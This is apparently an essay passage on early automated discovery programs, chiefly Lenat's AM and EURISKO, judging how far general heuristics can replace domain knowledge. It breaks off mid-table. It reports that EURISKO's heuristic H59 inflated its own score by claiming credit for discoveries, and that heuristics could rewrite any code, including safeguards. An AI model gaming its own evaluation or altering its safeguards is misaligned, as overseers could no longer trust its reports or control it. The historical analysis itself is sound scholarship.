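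This experiment shows that the part of discovery BACON models is real, but it also supports the critics. If some students can find the law in one session, Kepler must have spent most of his time on the rest of the work.

The history of Kepler's third law doesn't clearly support either side. Nicolaus Copernicus had published rough values for the planets' distances and periods in 1543, but Kepler didn't find the law until 1618, so having good variables was evidently not enough. Part of the trouble was that Copernicus's values were inaccurate. He put Saturn's distance from the Sun at about 9.17 times the Earth's, which makes D³/P² about 0.89 instead of 1. BACON would need a generous tolerance to treat this ratio as constant, and its programmers set the tolerance. Kepler also had a reason to look for a connection, because he believed that the Sun drives the planets around.

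Kulkarni and Simon addressed another gap in 1988 with KEKADA, a program that chooses experiments. They based it on the biochemist Hans Krebs's discovery of how the body makes urea. KEKADA used general heuristics, such as investigating a surprising result further, but it also needed heuristics specific to biochemistry. Modeling scientists' daily work more closely seems to have required more knowledge of their field.

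### How much help is fair?

A program needs a stated problem before it can solve anything, so what a programmer supplies should not all count as domain knowledge. A fairer standard is to allow whatever an intelligent newcomer would need to be told before starting. For the GPS logic problem, this includes the rules for changing expressions but not the table listing which rule to try for each difference. An astronomer could give BACON the measurements, but would have to include many other columns, such as each planet's brightness and size, along with the two that matter.

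By this standard, none of these programs shows that general heuristics are enough without knowledge of the field. GPS comes closest in breadth, but people adjusted it for each task. BACON used the same heuristics in several sciences, but on carefully chosen data. None of the programs invented a device.

BACON's heuristics were general, but the program had no way to decide which quantities to look at. Other general heuristics might do that by proposing new concepts and judging which were worth pursuing, so BACON's failure does not prove that general heuristics cannot replace domain-specific intuition. Lenat's AM was an attempt to use such heuristics in mathematics, where the program could generate its own data.

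## Why did AM rediscover so much mathematics, and why did it stop?

AM began with simple concepts about sets and went on to define numbers, multiplication and primes, although nobody had given it a problem to solve. Douglas Lenat wrote the program for his doctorate at Stanford, and his thesis, *AM* (Lenat, 1976), concluded that a few hundred heuristics can guide a program to worthwhile new concepts. The physicist Stephen Wolfram was sceptical when he met Lenat a few years later. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) recalls asking what Lenat had put in and what he had got out, and the second question turned out to be much easier to answer.

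### How AM worked

AM stores each concept as a frame, a record with about 25 labelled slots. Lenat's typical example is the record for prime numbers, which includes these entries:

| Slot | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | Numbers with exactly two divisors |
| Examples | 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 |
| Near misses | 0, 1 |
| Specialisations | Odd primes, prime pairs |
| Conjectures | Every number has a unique factorisation into primes |
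| Worth | 800 (out of 1,000) |

AM wrote this record itself. It started with 115 concepts, such as "delete" and "equality", and most of their slots were blank. It had no concept of number or proof.

AM works only by choosing a slot and trying to fill it. It keeps an agenda of possible tasks, each with reasons for doing it. For example, "find examples of primes" might be on the agenda because AM has just defined primes and has no examples yet. A second reason would raise the task's priority. AM carries out the task with the best reasons, which usually adds new tasks to the agenda, then repeats. Lenat's later summary, *AM article for AI Handbook* (1979), describes the design as a blend of heuristic search, if-then rules, frames and best-first search (always working on the most promising option).

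AM's 243 heuristics (about 250 by the thesis's count) propose tasks, fill slots, define new concepts, or rate how interesting a concept is. Lenat attached each heuristic to a concept, and it also applies to everything that falls under that concept. A heuristic about operations therefore applies to addition as soon as AM has defined addition.

### From sets to prime numbers

AM reached prime numbers in roughly these steps:

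1. AM looks for pairs of equal sets and finds very few. One of its heuristics is that if ten times as many cases fail a test as pass it, a weaker test might be more interesting. AM weakens equality and gets "has the same length as".
2. An operation called Canonize looks for a standard form that all collections of the same length share. It replaces every item with the symbol T, so (a b c) becomes (T T T). Lenat, sitting at the terminal, names these collections "numbers".
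3. AM applies its existing operations to numbers. Joining (T T) and (T T T) gives (T T T T T), which is addition, and repeating addition gives multiplication.
4. Another heuristic recommends looking at the inverse of any interesting function. The inverse of multiplication leads to divisors.
5. If a function's results have an order, AM considers the inputs that give extreme results. Sets of divisors can be ordered by size, so AM looks at numbers with very few divisors. Only 1 has a single divisor. The numbers 2, 3, 5 and 7 have two, while 4, 9, 25 and 49 have three.

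AM found that the numbers with three divisors are the squares of the numbers with two, which are the primes. Because this link was unexpected, AM rated primes as more interesting. It then conjectured that each number has a unique factorisation into primes and that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture. AM could only check examples, so it proved neither.

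The fifth step also works at the other extreme, where it gives numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, which has six. Lenat hadn't met this concept before, although the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied it in 1915.

### How often were AM's concepts worthwhile?

Lenat (1977), in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, reports that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts and theorems in one hour. It found no mathematics that was new to the world without human help. Lenat himself judged which concepts were worthwhile, and he acknowledged that this can be judged only in hindsight.

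AM also produced many useless concepts. For example, it combined "insert into a set" with "is equal to" and got an operation that checks whether x equals y, then puts the answer, true or false, into the set z. The proportion of such concepts grew as AM moved further from its starting point, and once it had been running for some time, fewer than 10% of its new concepts were useful.

AM had particular trouble with prime numbers. It tried restricting addition to primes, which meant asking when p + q = r for three primes. Two odd primes add up to an even number, so p or q must be 2, and the other two primes must differ by 2. AM had found a roundabout definition of twin primes, such as 11 and 13. But combining primes with addition mostly produces nonsense or problems that are far too hard, because primes are defined by multiplication. Someone who knew number theory would have expected this, but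 AM had no heuristic for it and no way to write one. It could create a new field, but it had to explore that field with the rules Lenat had written for sets, functions and concepts in general.

### Ritchie and Hanna's critique

Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna (1984) doubted that the published heuristics explained AM's successes at all. They used the program to illustrate a wider complaint that researchers were building impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them. The AM thesis lists the heuristics in English and prints the original Lisp code for only two concepts, so readers could not easily check what the rules did.

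Ritchie and Hanna's first objection concerns AM's structure. Lenat had written that the program's whole control structure was to choose the top task and carry it out. But they found that he had mixed some heuristics into the code that carries out tasks, instead of writing them as separate rules. Other heuristics had conditions that depended on what AM had done earlier, which the published if-then format could not express.

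They also objected to vague wording. One rule applies when two expressions are "structurally similar", and another replaces a value with a "very similar" one. A program can't follow either rule until someone writes a procedure that determines what counts as similar. That procedure could be trivial, or it could account for most of the discovery.

Canonize, for example, requires several steps, although its instruction to "find a standard form" sounds like a single general one. The program must determine that changing the items in a list preserves its length but adding an item does not, then use this result to construct a function. A programmer who already has numbers in mind can easily write a version of Canonize that handles this case well and few others.

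The last objection is that the user could have steered AM. One rule raises the priority of any task involving a concept that the user has recently mentioned. Suppose AM has dozens of tasks on its agenda when it creates collections of Ts, and Lenat recognises them and types in the name "numbers". If this counts as a mention, tasks about numbers move up the agenda. Lenat could have steered AM towards arithmetic this way without giving it any mathematical facts, because he already knew which of its concepts would be fruitful.

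### Lenat and Brown's reply

Lenat said that he strongly agreed with the moral of the critique but wished it had examined someone else's program. He admitted that AM's code made him shudder when he looked at it again after seven years. He and the computer scientist John Seely Brown then published a reply that dealt less with individual rules than with why AM had worked.

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown still call the heuristics AM's source of power, but they also credit Lisp, the language Lenat wrote AM in. AM worked by modifying short Lisp programs, and these often happen to define useful mathematics.

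This was a large concession to the critics, because it means that a program that simply generated enough short Lisp programs would also produce some that a mathematician could recognise as important concepts. Lenat and Brown found this interesting in its own right and suggested looking for languages in which short programs would express important concepts from other fields.

They also asked where the meaning of AM's concepts lies. AM could manipulate (T T T), but it took a person to see it as the number three. Lenat may also have dismissed some of AM's concepts only because he didn't recognise them. I think this makes the reported hit rate less reliable, but it doesn't make AM's path from sets to primes less real.

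### Why small changes to Lisp gave good mathematics

Lisp grew out of the mathematical theory of functions. It represents both data and programs as lists, so one Lisp program can easily delete or replace part of another. AM often generalised a concept by making this kind of edit.

The first step towards numbers is a good example. To test whether two lists are equal, a Lisp program can do the following:

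- If either list has run out, check that the other has too.
- Otherwise, check that the first items are equal **and** that the rest of the two lists are equal.

Deleting the check on the first items from AM's program for list equality leaves a program that moves along both lists and reports whether they end together, which is a test for equal length. Deleting the check on the rest instead leaves a test for whether the two lists begin with the same item. Both deletions produce meaningful concepts, but if AM had stored equality as a huge table of answers for pairs of lists, changing one entry would only have produced equality with a pointless exception.

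Lenat and Brown discuss another example, the concept SetOfSets. In English, its definition is "x is a set, and every member of x is a set". Small changes to this sentence have the following effects:

- Changing the second "set" to "number" gives sets of numbers.
- Changing the first "set" to "list" gives lists of sets.
- Changing "every" to "some" gives sets with at least one set among their members.
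- Changing the second "a set" to "a SetOfSets" makes the definition refer to itself. It then describes sets that contain only sets at every level, which are the standard objects of modern set theory.

A program can make these changes without understanding what a set is. Someone has already chosen a language in which "set", "every" and "member" are single words, so a single change can turn one useful concept into another. In the terms used earlier for Levin's search, the language saves many bits.

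This also helps explain why AM slowed down. If a definition has five places where AM can make a change, and two of the changes lead to something useful, the hit rate is 40%. If a later definition has 50 such places and still only two useful changes, the hit rate is 4%. Naming concepts keeps definitions shorter but doesn't remove the problem. By the time AM reached primes, its definitions formed a chain that led back to lists of Ts, and small edits to list-processing code no longer corresponded to natural steps in number theory.

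On this account, either good new heuristics or a better language for number theory could have helped AM avoid the bad changes among the 50, the heuristics by ruling them out and the language by making them harder to express. AM could not produce either one. Lenat later found that the same kind of editing also worked badly on heuristics, a problem he took up in EURISKO.

### The missing experiment

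Neither side measured how much Lisp contributed, so its role is easy to exaggerate. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success for its interesting behaviour but a methodological failure, because nobody had done the follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed. A simple study would have kept AM's Lisp editing operations but chosen among them at random. If that version also reached primes fairly quickly, AM's success would be due mostly to the representation.

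In experiments for his thesis, Lenat found that AM coped with many kinds of "de-tuning" better than he expected, while a few starting concepts, especially equality, greatly affected its behaviour. This fits the later diagnosis quite well. If AM still performed well after Lenat upset its carefully set priorities, those priorities probably weren't essential to its success. Another possible explanation is that many of the heuristics recommended the same good tasks, so AM could do without some of them.

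Researchers may now be able to settle this. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* reports that AM's code turned up in a public archive after Lenat's death in 2023, when password protection on his files ended. The people who found it thought it looked complete but hadn't yet tried to run it.

### CYRANO and HR

In the 1980s, Kenneth Haase at MIT tried to work out what a discovery program needs besides a good starting language. He pointed out that any fixed vocabulary supports only a limited number of simple definitions. To go further, a program must build new discoveries from its earlier ones, and the number of possible concepts then grows exponentially with each cycle. He built a program called CYRANO to develop these ideas.

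Haase agreed that Lisp had given AM a good start, but he thought that keeping the language well suited to the subject as concepts accumulated was at least as important. AM instead added new concepts on top of old ones without reorganising the language underneath. CYRANO made this diagnosis clearer but didn't lead to a new run of mathematical discoveries, so reorganising the language remained a largely unproven remedy.

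HR is a better test of whether Lisp itself was essential. Simon Colton developed it in the late 1990s with Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh, and it is named for the mathematicians Hardy and Ramanujan. HR stores each concept as a table of examples and builds new tables with about ten general production rules, such as counting, combining two tables, and keeping only the rows with a given value.

Suppose HR has a table listing the divisors of each number. Its counting rule produces a second table giving the number of divisors. Keeping only the numbers with exactly two divisors then gives the primes, so HR reaches them in two steps. It can also combine the two tables to find numbers whose divisor count is one of their divisors. For example, 8 qualifies because it has four divisors and 4 divides 8, but 10 doesn't, because it also has four divisors and 4 doesn't divide 10. The sequence begins 1, 2, 8,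 9, 12.

Colton called these refactorable numbers and at first thought they were new, but two mathematicians had defined them in 1990. They are more interesting than true-or-false values inserted into a set. For example, every odd refactorable number is a perfect square. Its count of divisors divides the number, so the count must be odd, and only squares have an odd number of divisors.

The same production rules also worked in graph theory and in algebra, where HR passed its conjectures to a separate program that tried to prove them. So a program can find worthwhile concepts without Lisp-style editing and with far fewer rules than AM. But Colton's tables and rules help HR in the same way Lisp helped AM, because mathematicians often define things by counting them or by asking whether an example exists, and HR can do either in one step. People also gave HR its starting concepts, including divisors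 in this case, and HR used an encyclopedia of known integer sequences to check which of its own sequences were new.

### General heuristics or mathematics in disguise?

The way Lenat collected AM's heuristics may partly explain its rediscoveries. He started with known discoveries, including primes, and worked backwards to simpler ideas, writing down a new rule whenever he needed one to explain a step. AM then ran these rules forwards. Rules chosen this way are likely to lead back to the same discoveries, even if none of the rules mentions primes.

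Even so, the heuristics did more than encode results Lenat already knew. The rule about extreme cases also led AM to numbers with very many divisors, a concept he hadn't known about. In another experiment, he added a couple of dozen concepts from plane geometry, and AM was almost as productive there as in its original field. According to Murdock's (1997) summary of another of Lenat's articles, many of a field's heuristics are specialised versions of more general ones, which would explain why some of AM's rules carried over to geometry.

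Geometry and number theory are both mathematics, though, and many of AM's rules refer to operations, inverses and predicates. Some would still make sense outside mathematics. Applied to paper clips, the rule about extreme cases would lead to examining clips with the fewest bends, which is reasonable. But Lisp has no special connection with wire, so random edits to a Lisp description of a clip would mostly produce useless tangles. An automated inventor would need a language suited to flat loops and a way to test the grip.

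AM therefore gives the strong reading little support. Its heuristics may have needed no knowledge of number theory, but they worked on a representation that already suited elementary mathematics, and a person who knew the subject judged the results. AM comes closer to the middle reading, because it used general rules to build specific concepts from its own examples. But that reading requires a program to produce new heuristics, and AM finished each run with the heuristics it started with.

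## Could EURISKO invent the domain-specific heuristics that AM lacked?

Lenat began EURISKO in 1976 because he wanted a program that, unlike AM, would write new heuristics as it ran. EURISKO is therefore the most direct early test of the middle reading, that general heuristics can produce the specific ones a field needs.

Lenat and Brown recall that it first looked straightforward to add "Heuretics", the study of heuristics, as one more field for AM to explore. But it took Lenat about six years to get good results.

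### Rules that edit other rules

EURISKO stores every heuristic as a record with labelled slots, in the same format as a concept such as "prime number" or "laser". A heuristic can therefore work on other heuristics, or even on itself. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, 1982) describes a rule that recommends looking for specialised versions of anything that is sometimes useful but sometimes wastes time. The rule itself fitted that description, so EURISKO applied it to itself and got several narrower rules, including one that recommends *extreme* specialisation for things that usually waste time.

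Early on, such edits almost never worked. Each heuristic had one slot for its if-part and one for its then-part, and each slot contained a large block of Lisp code, sometimes more than a page long. A small change to that code usually made the heuristic useless or harmful. Editing Lisp had worked for AM because Lisp suits mathematics, but it doesn't particularly suit heuristics.

Lenat dealt with this by splitting the code into smaller pieces. Many rules ended by printing a message, for instance, so he created a slot for final messages, moved each message there and deleted the printing commands from the rules. As he did the same for other common tests and actions, the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and edits began to produce a high proportion of good rules.

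EURISKO also created some slots without help. Many rules tested whether the current task was to simulate some kind of object, so EURISKO defined a slot called IfSimulating. A rule about heat in electronic devices then needed only the entry "PhysicalDevice" in that slot. Replacing this entry with "FleetBattle" would give a rule that is probably false but makes sense, whereas a random change to the old code would usually give nonsense. On average, EURISKO defined one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found.

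Lenat concluded that a suitable representation was even more necessary than new heuristics. This is a problem for the middle reading, because a person did much of the work of finding a good language for heuristics, and general rules could do little to improve each other until he had found one.

Once it had that language, EURISKO could write rules to avoid repeating its own mistakes. In one episode, a rule called H12 had often been successful, so another rule triggered an attempt to generalise it. EURISKO changed H12's first test from "A and B" to "A or B". The new version passed this test more often, but on the extra occasions it always failed a stricter test, so it was no more useful than H12. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, such as "never replace AND with OR in an if-part". It followed each new rule only some of the time while recording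 how they performed, and two became permanent, one of them in modified form.

### The 1981 fleet

EURISKO's most famous success was in Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game based on the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, following more than a hundred pages of rules. The battles need little tactical skill, so the better-designed fleet usually wins. A ship has about 50 parameters with roughly 10 values each, so there are about 10⁵⁰ possible ships. A fleet can contain up to 100 ships.

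Lenat had never played the game. He entered 146 concepts by hand, covering weapons, kinds of damage and the rest of the rules, and gave EURISKO a starting fleet of twenty large ships. The game's designers had calculated that about twenty huge ships were best, and most other entrants brought similar fleets.

EURISKO improved the fleet by repeating these steps:

1. Change the design, for example by adding ships or armour.
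2. Simulate a battle between two fleets, which took between 2 and 30 minutes.
3. Compare the fleets and write several rules, each of which would favour the winner.
4. Check these rules against earlier battles. If more than one survives, build fleets that follow one rule and break the others.
5. Use the surviving rules to guide the next changes.

If the winning fleet had thicker armour and smaller ships, either difference could explain the win. EURISKO would then build one fleet with thick armour and large ships, and another with thin armour and small ships, and let them fight. The airplane inventors rarely managed to separate causes this way, partly because each of their tests required a new machine.

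The changes were random at first, but EURISKO soon found that more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour all helped. It also found a broader pattern, that the best value for almost any parameter is nearly, but not quite, the most extreme one allowed. The final fleet had 96 ships when it could have had 100, and most of them were slow and heavily armoured, with a large number of small missiles. A typical battle went like this:

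| Exchanges of fire | EURISKO's ships | Opponent's ships |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 20 |
| 1 | 81 | 15 |
| 2 | 70 | 11 |
| 4 | 46 | 1 |

One more exchange defeated the opponent. The fleet won the national tournament in July 1981. After its first battle, most opponents resigned within a round or two.

The fleet also included a tiny, extremely agile ship that normal weapons could not hit. If a battle went badly, the player could leave this ship in front, withdraw the others for repairs and then start again. In the final, Lenat explained this to his opponent, who did some calculations and surrendered.

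EURISKO found many such tricks. Under the rules, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 99 fell to 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit then reduced the crew to 100, which was still enough. Lenat said that the program had found loopholes in the game rather than fundamental rules of fleet design, and that few of its findings would apply to real navies. He thought its lack of common sense had helped, because most human players copied what works in real life.

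### New rules, new fleets

After 1981 the organisers banned repairs, which made the unhittable ship almost worthless. EURISKO won the national tournament again in 1982, this time with ships that were mostly very fast and had no armour.

A regional tournament in February 1982 is more informative, because the organisers announced a dozen rule changes only a couple of days beforehand. One change made victory depend on the cost of the damage, and another limited battles to 40 exchanges of fire. EURISKO used its rule about nearly extreme values to design a large ship with huge weapons and no defences. A player could build 40 and send out one per exchange. Each one sank, but opponents had spent so much on protection that it did more expensive damage than it suffered, and the fleet won.

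This is the best evidence from Traveller for the middle reading. Many of the old designs had become useless or illegal, but a heuristic EURISKO had learned from them still shortened the search. Lenat and colleagues say that without such rules the program would have had to evolve a fleet from scratch. But they didn't test this by running EURISKO without the rules, and the new problem was a variant of the old one.

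### Lenat's share of the win

By 1982 EURISKO had used 1,300 hours of computing time on Traveller. Lenat checked its work about every 12 hours, or roughly 108 times. He deleted heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and thought neither could have won alone.

The published accounts differ a little on how much EURISKO recognised by itself. Lenat wrote in 1983 that it had recognised the significance of most of its innovations. But according to the earlier article by Lenat and colleagues, it did not fully appreciate the unhittable ship. Lenat noticed one morning that a small lifeboat had survived the destruction of its fleet, and made sure that the tournament fleet included one.

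Lenat was open about his role, but the 60/40 split is only an impression. He doesn't say how many rules he deleted or how many of those were bad. He does say that the errors he caught would have wasted a great deal of time before EURISKO corrected them, which suggests that the program might have found a similar fleet without him, though perhaps not before the tournament.

### Circuits in three dimensions

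Lenat next worked with William Sutherland and the electronics professor James Gibbons, who had built the first "high-rise" chips, which stack several layers of circuits. Nobody had much experience designing such chips, so there were no experts whose rules a programmer could copy.

In a first experiment, EURISKO combined regions of treated silicon and electric fields. It quickly reinvented the diode and several kinds of transistor. Lenat and colleagues were not impressed, because they had chosen the building blocks so that these devices would have short descriptions.

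They then switched to a simpler model, in which a device is a three-dimensional stack of equal-sized tiles. Each tile is metal, insulator, plain silicon, or silicon treated in one of two ways, called n and p. The program tried arrangements without heuristics for thousands of hours and found almost nothing useful. One apparent success was a compact memory circuit, but it would have worked only if twisted into a Möbius strip, because EURISKO had introduced a bug into its own code and was treating the device's right-hand edge as if it joined the left-hand edge upside down.

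In the third experiment, EURISKO could use general heuristics from its other fields, and half of its first twelve designs were valuable. The rule responsible was "make the structure more symmetrical". EURISKO started with an ordinary transistor, in which a plain tile sits between two n tiles and under a metal tile. A high voltage on the metal connects the two n tiles. Adding a second metal tile under the plain tile makes the device symmetrical, and a high voltage on either metal tile then connects the n tiles, so the device computes "A or B".

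With p tiles, a low voltage makes the connection, so the same shape computes "not both A and B". The twelfth design combined the two functions in one device, and Gibbons built it in April 1982. Gibbons had already used one of the six valuable designs in his first high-rise chip, so not all of them were new.

It is hard to tell how much the heuristics helped, because Lenat and colleagues published conflicting hit rates. They say that unguided search produced fewer than one valuable device in a billion. They can't have measured this, because a billion devices at 0.9 seconds each would take 250,000 hours. Elsewhere in the same article, they say heuristics raised the rate from one in 10,000 to one in 10. Guided search took 30 seconds per device, so by those figures the time needed to find a valuable device fell from two and a half hours to five minutes.

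In 1983, however, Lenat reported about one interesting device per 500 plausible candidates. At 30 seconds each, that is more than four hours per device, slower than the unguided search at one in 10,000. The three figures may measure different things, and the rate probably fell after the first dozen designs. The symmetry rule clearly produced good devices, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

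The circuit results seem to support the strong reading, that general heuristics are enough without knowledge of the field, more than the middle reading, because the rule that worked was already in the program and contained no knowledge of electronics. But people had put their knowledge of electronics into the tiles and the simulator, and had chosen a level of detail at which Gibbons could build what the program designed. Lenat and colleagues also list a few new rules specific to high-rise chips, such as running wires north–south in every second metal layer and east–west in the others. They report no test of whether these rules improved the hit rate.

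### Did EURISKO do better than AM in mathematics?

Lenat gave EURISKO about 200 mathematical concepts and ran it for about 500 hours. It considered another 1,000 concepts and rated 200 of them interesting, and people later agreed. These 200 included 7 new kinds of slot and 11 new heuristics, or about one heuristic for every 45 hours of computing.

One of the 11 came from EURISKO's experience with multiplication. Multiplying numbers is quick, but the inverse, finding all the ways to factorise a number, is slow. EURISKO concluded that it was usually worth looking for a fast way to compute a function's inverse, even if the inverse would be used only once. This is good advice, but it applies to functions in general.

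Lenat reports that EURISKO found no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. This result matters more than the tournaments for judging his original plan, because AM had run into trouble in number theory for lack of such heuristics. He suggests that mathematicians had already found most of what is easy to find in these fields, or that he had represented the mathematics in too rigid and traditional a way. The first explanation doesn't seem sufficient, since a heuristic that mathematicians already know can still be new to a program, as AM's rediscoveries were.

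### Programming and simulated evolution

Lisp has two tests for equality. EQUAL checks whether two things have the same contents, while EQ checks whether they are the same object in memory. EQ is faster, but it can treat two lists with the same contents as different. EURISKO started with the general rule that if one function can often replace another and uses fewer resources, the program should replace it. It specialised this to "if you can use EQ instead of EQUAL, do it to save time", which Lenat recognised as valid advice.

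It is difficult to know when EQ can replace EQUAL. EURISKO occasionally improved its own code by making this replacement, but most of the changes introduced bugs. The program had learned a domain-specific heuristic without a good enough if-part.

A simulation of biological evolution gave better results. EURISKO identified which changes tended to occur together in successful animals, then made those changes together more often. For instance, animals that became worse at fighting did better if they also became more alert to nearby predators. Lenat reports that evolution made almost no progress when mutations were random but advanced quickly when the learned heuristics guided them. This comparison, which the Traveller experiments lack, favours the middle reading. But Lenat gives no figures, and a simulated world may contain simpler regularities than the real one.

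### Low scores for weak methods, and a high score for H59

EURISKO gave each heuristic a score called Worth, from 0 to 1,000, based on how useful it had been. Weak methods such as generate-and-test and hill climbing had fairly low scores because few of them had ever produced a useful result when the program ran them as rules. Lenat found that devising a specific heuristic for a new situation was usually more efficient than following a very general one.

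This is weaker evidence against the strong reading than it may seem. The procedure for designing the fleets was to change a design, test it and keep the winner, which is hill climbing, a weak method, with some learned guidance. The Worth scores didn't reflect its contribution because the procedure was built into the program and was not one of the rules being scored.

The scores could also be badly wrong. H59, one of the first heuristics EURISKO wrote, soon reached a Worth of 999 by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture. Heuristics could change any of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard, so Lenat moved a small part of the code out of their reach. Another new heuristic recommended deleting every heuristic the program had written, but luckily it was one of the first to be deleted.

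Even a good rule could come from a mistaken explanation. Ships with energy guns kept losing, and EURISKO concluded that a weapon that can't hit anything at long range isn't worth having in large numbers. Lenat thought this was sensible advice, but the main problem with energy guns was that opponents could buy enough armour to stop them.

A fleet is much easier to evaluate than a heuristic. EURISKO could compare two fleets by having them fight, but a heuristic's value depends on everything the program later does with it. Lenat estimated that testing a heuristic takes about ten times as much work as testing a concept, because the program may have to create and test a dozen concepts to do it.

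### Which fields suit this kind of program?

Lenat drew up a list of conditions that a field should meet if a program like AM or EURISKO is to make discoveries in it:

- People have explored the field very little.
- The program can carry out experiments or simulate them.
- The search space is too large for exhaustive search, but not too large for heuristics. One interesting circuit in 500 was about right. At one in five nobody would need such a program, and at one in a billion it would have been hopeless in the 1980s.
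- The field has many kinds of objects and operations, with many relationships between them.
- Many heuristics apply, and no good algorithm exists.
- The program has heuristics for generating candidates, for discarding bad ones early and for evaluating the rest.
- The program's language suits the field.

To discover new heuristics as well as new concepts, a program needs a field that meets the same conditions to an extreme degree, ideally one so new that it has no experts. Traveller and high-rise circuits came closest, and EURISKO found its most valuable heuristics there. Lenat admitted that this reasoning was circular, because he had derived the conditions from the same experiences.

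EURISKO did best where no expert had any intuition to replace, so the list is limited evidence about replacing human intuition. This limitation matters less for the newest part of an invention, which has no experts either.

The need for a simulator is a bigger obstacle. Lenat pointed out that a program with a simulator based on Newton's physics might rediscover Newton's laws but could never find Einstein's. Errors in a simulator are just as serious. A simulator built from the figures the Wrights first relied on would have greatly overestimated the lift of their 1901 glider. EURISKO could have worked on the design for a thousand hours without discovering that the figures were wrong. It might have found designs that exploited the errors, as it exploited the loopholes in Traveller.

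### Discounting the human filter

Even if we give EURISKO no credit for choosing among its rules, the evidence that it was good at proposing rules and designs is fairly strong. In a game Lenat had never played, it started from the kind of fleet that almost everyone else used and proposed rules and designs he hadn't thought of. The circuits provide similar evidence, since Lenat and colleagues found it extremely unintuitive that the twelfth device was possible at all.

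There is much less evidence that EURISKO could evaluate its own heuristics. In Traveller, the simulator judged the fleets well, but Lenat regularly judged the heuristics himself. H59 shows why he was right not to leave this to the program. The H12 episode and the simulated evolution suggest that EURISKO could sometimes pick out good heuristics by itself, but Lenat describes both only briefly. There was little time for human filtering in the February 1982 tournament, but the heuristics EURISKO used had already survived Lenat's reviews.

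It is also unclear how much the learned heuristics contributed to the first tournament win. Nobody seems to have tried the same simulator with a program that changed fleets at random, kept the winners and learned no rules. If the game had many loopholes, such a program might have found some in 1,300 hours. Lenat thought a random search was unlikely to succeed in such a large space, which is true of picking fleets blindly but less obviously true of hill climbing from a reasonable start.

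On balance, EURISKO supports a modest version of the middle reading. General heuristics can produce useful domain-specific ones, at least when a good simulator is available and a person has designed a suitable language. EURISKO's record doesn't show that a program can keep doing this unsupervised, and in number theory it found no powerful specific rules even with supervision.

### Has anyone repeated the results?

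The closest attempt at replication was Haase's CYRANO. Haase (1986) explains in *Discovery Systems* that he worked from published reports, conversations with Lenat and some hours of using EURISKO at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. His prototype copied most of EURISKO's control structure and representation and reproduced about half of AM's reported performance. He reported no fleet or circuit designs, so his work provides little evidence about EURISKO's best-known results.

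Haase also doubted the use of heuristics to repair other heuristics. He noted that EURISKO's methods for forming new concepts had become general principles that work in many fields, much like those he had built into CYRANO from the start. But he thought dismissing Lenat's approach would be unfair, because a program still has to learn which lines of research are fruitful in each new field. CYRANO had not solved that problem either. In a later paper, *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) concedes that the program had not yet advanced far enough to show how to choose among possible new abstractions.

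Dietterich's complaint about the lack of follow-up studies on AM also applies to EURISKO. For decades outsiders could not have done such studies, because Lenat kept the code private and later said he had no copy. EURISKO's code was later found in the same archive as AM's. According to an update to *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, a user has since run EURISKO "with almost no changes" on a modern version of Interlisp, the dialect of Lisp that Lenat used.

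So far this shows only that the program runs. The public copy of Lenat's code comes with instructions for compiling and starting it, but no new results. The archive also contains files related to Traveller, though it is less clear which files belong together than for AM. If someone can reassemble the 1981 version, a modern computer should get through 1,300 hours of that era's computing quickly. The most useful experiment would be to run it several times without human review, then again with rule-learning switched off, and have the resulting fleets fight each other.

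### From EURISKO to Cyc

In the mid-1980s, Lenat turned from EURISKO to Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. According to the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, he originally started Cyc to supply EURISKO with general knowledge.

The Traveller work shows why he might have wanted this. EURISKO needed 146 new concepts to play one game, and most of them were useless for designing circuits. In a 1983 passage reproduced in *Doug Lenat* (2023), Lenat and Brown call knowledge acquisition the main bottleneck in building large AI programs, and say that finding a suitable representation contributes to this bottleneck as seriously as getting the knowledge out of people. They still hoped then that EURISKO would extend its own vocabulary as it entered new fields. Cyc was based on the expectation that people would have to supply a great deal of knowledge first.

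## Can a catalogue of inventive principles stand in for an inventor's knowledge?

Lenat expected Cyc to need a vast number of facts. The Soviet engineer Genrich Altshuller believed that people in different fields keep solving the same kinds of problem in the same ways. If he was right, inventors could manage with a much shorter list. From the 1950s, he and many collaborators searched patents from all branches of engineering for recurring solutions. They turned these into a method called TRIZ, from the Russian for "theory of inventive problem solving".

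TRIZ starts from a *technical contradiction*, in which improving one feature of a device makes another unacceptably worse. For example, making a car faster increases its fuel consumption. Sushkov, Mars and Wognum, in *Introduction to TIPS* (1995), call a problem inventive if knowledge from its own field offers no satisfactory solution. The solution often lies in another field, and TRIZ is meant to direct the search there.

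Sushkov and colleagues give the example of a glass factory where the rollers that carried soft, hot glass damaged its surface. Smoothing the glass afterwards would have made the process much more complicated. A TRIZ principle recommends replacing mechanical parts with something that acts on a much smaller scale, and they say this led Altshuller to the idea of floating the glass on molten metal. They date the example to the 1960s, but the British firm Pilkington had announced a process for floating glass on molten tin in 1959. The principle clearly describes a good invention, but it may not have led someone who hadn't heard of float glass to the idea.

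### A long pipe in a kiln

Altshuller's best-known tool is a matrix based on 39 general parameters, such as strength, speed and the weight of a moving object. The user finds the row for the parameter to improve and the column for the one that gets worse. The cell where they meet lists up to four of TRIZ's 40 inventive principles, with the most promising first. In Lenat's terms, the principles are very general heuristics, and the matrix supplies their if-parts, the conditions under which to try them.

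Sushkov and colleagues apply TRIZ to the problem of moving steel pipes through a kiln. Short pipes move easily, but long ones are too heavy to. The table shows how the work is divided between TRIZ and the engineer.

| Step | TRIZ provides | The engineer must know |
|---|---|---|
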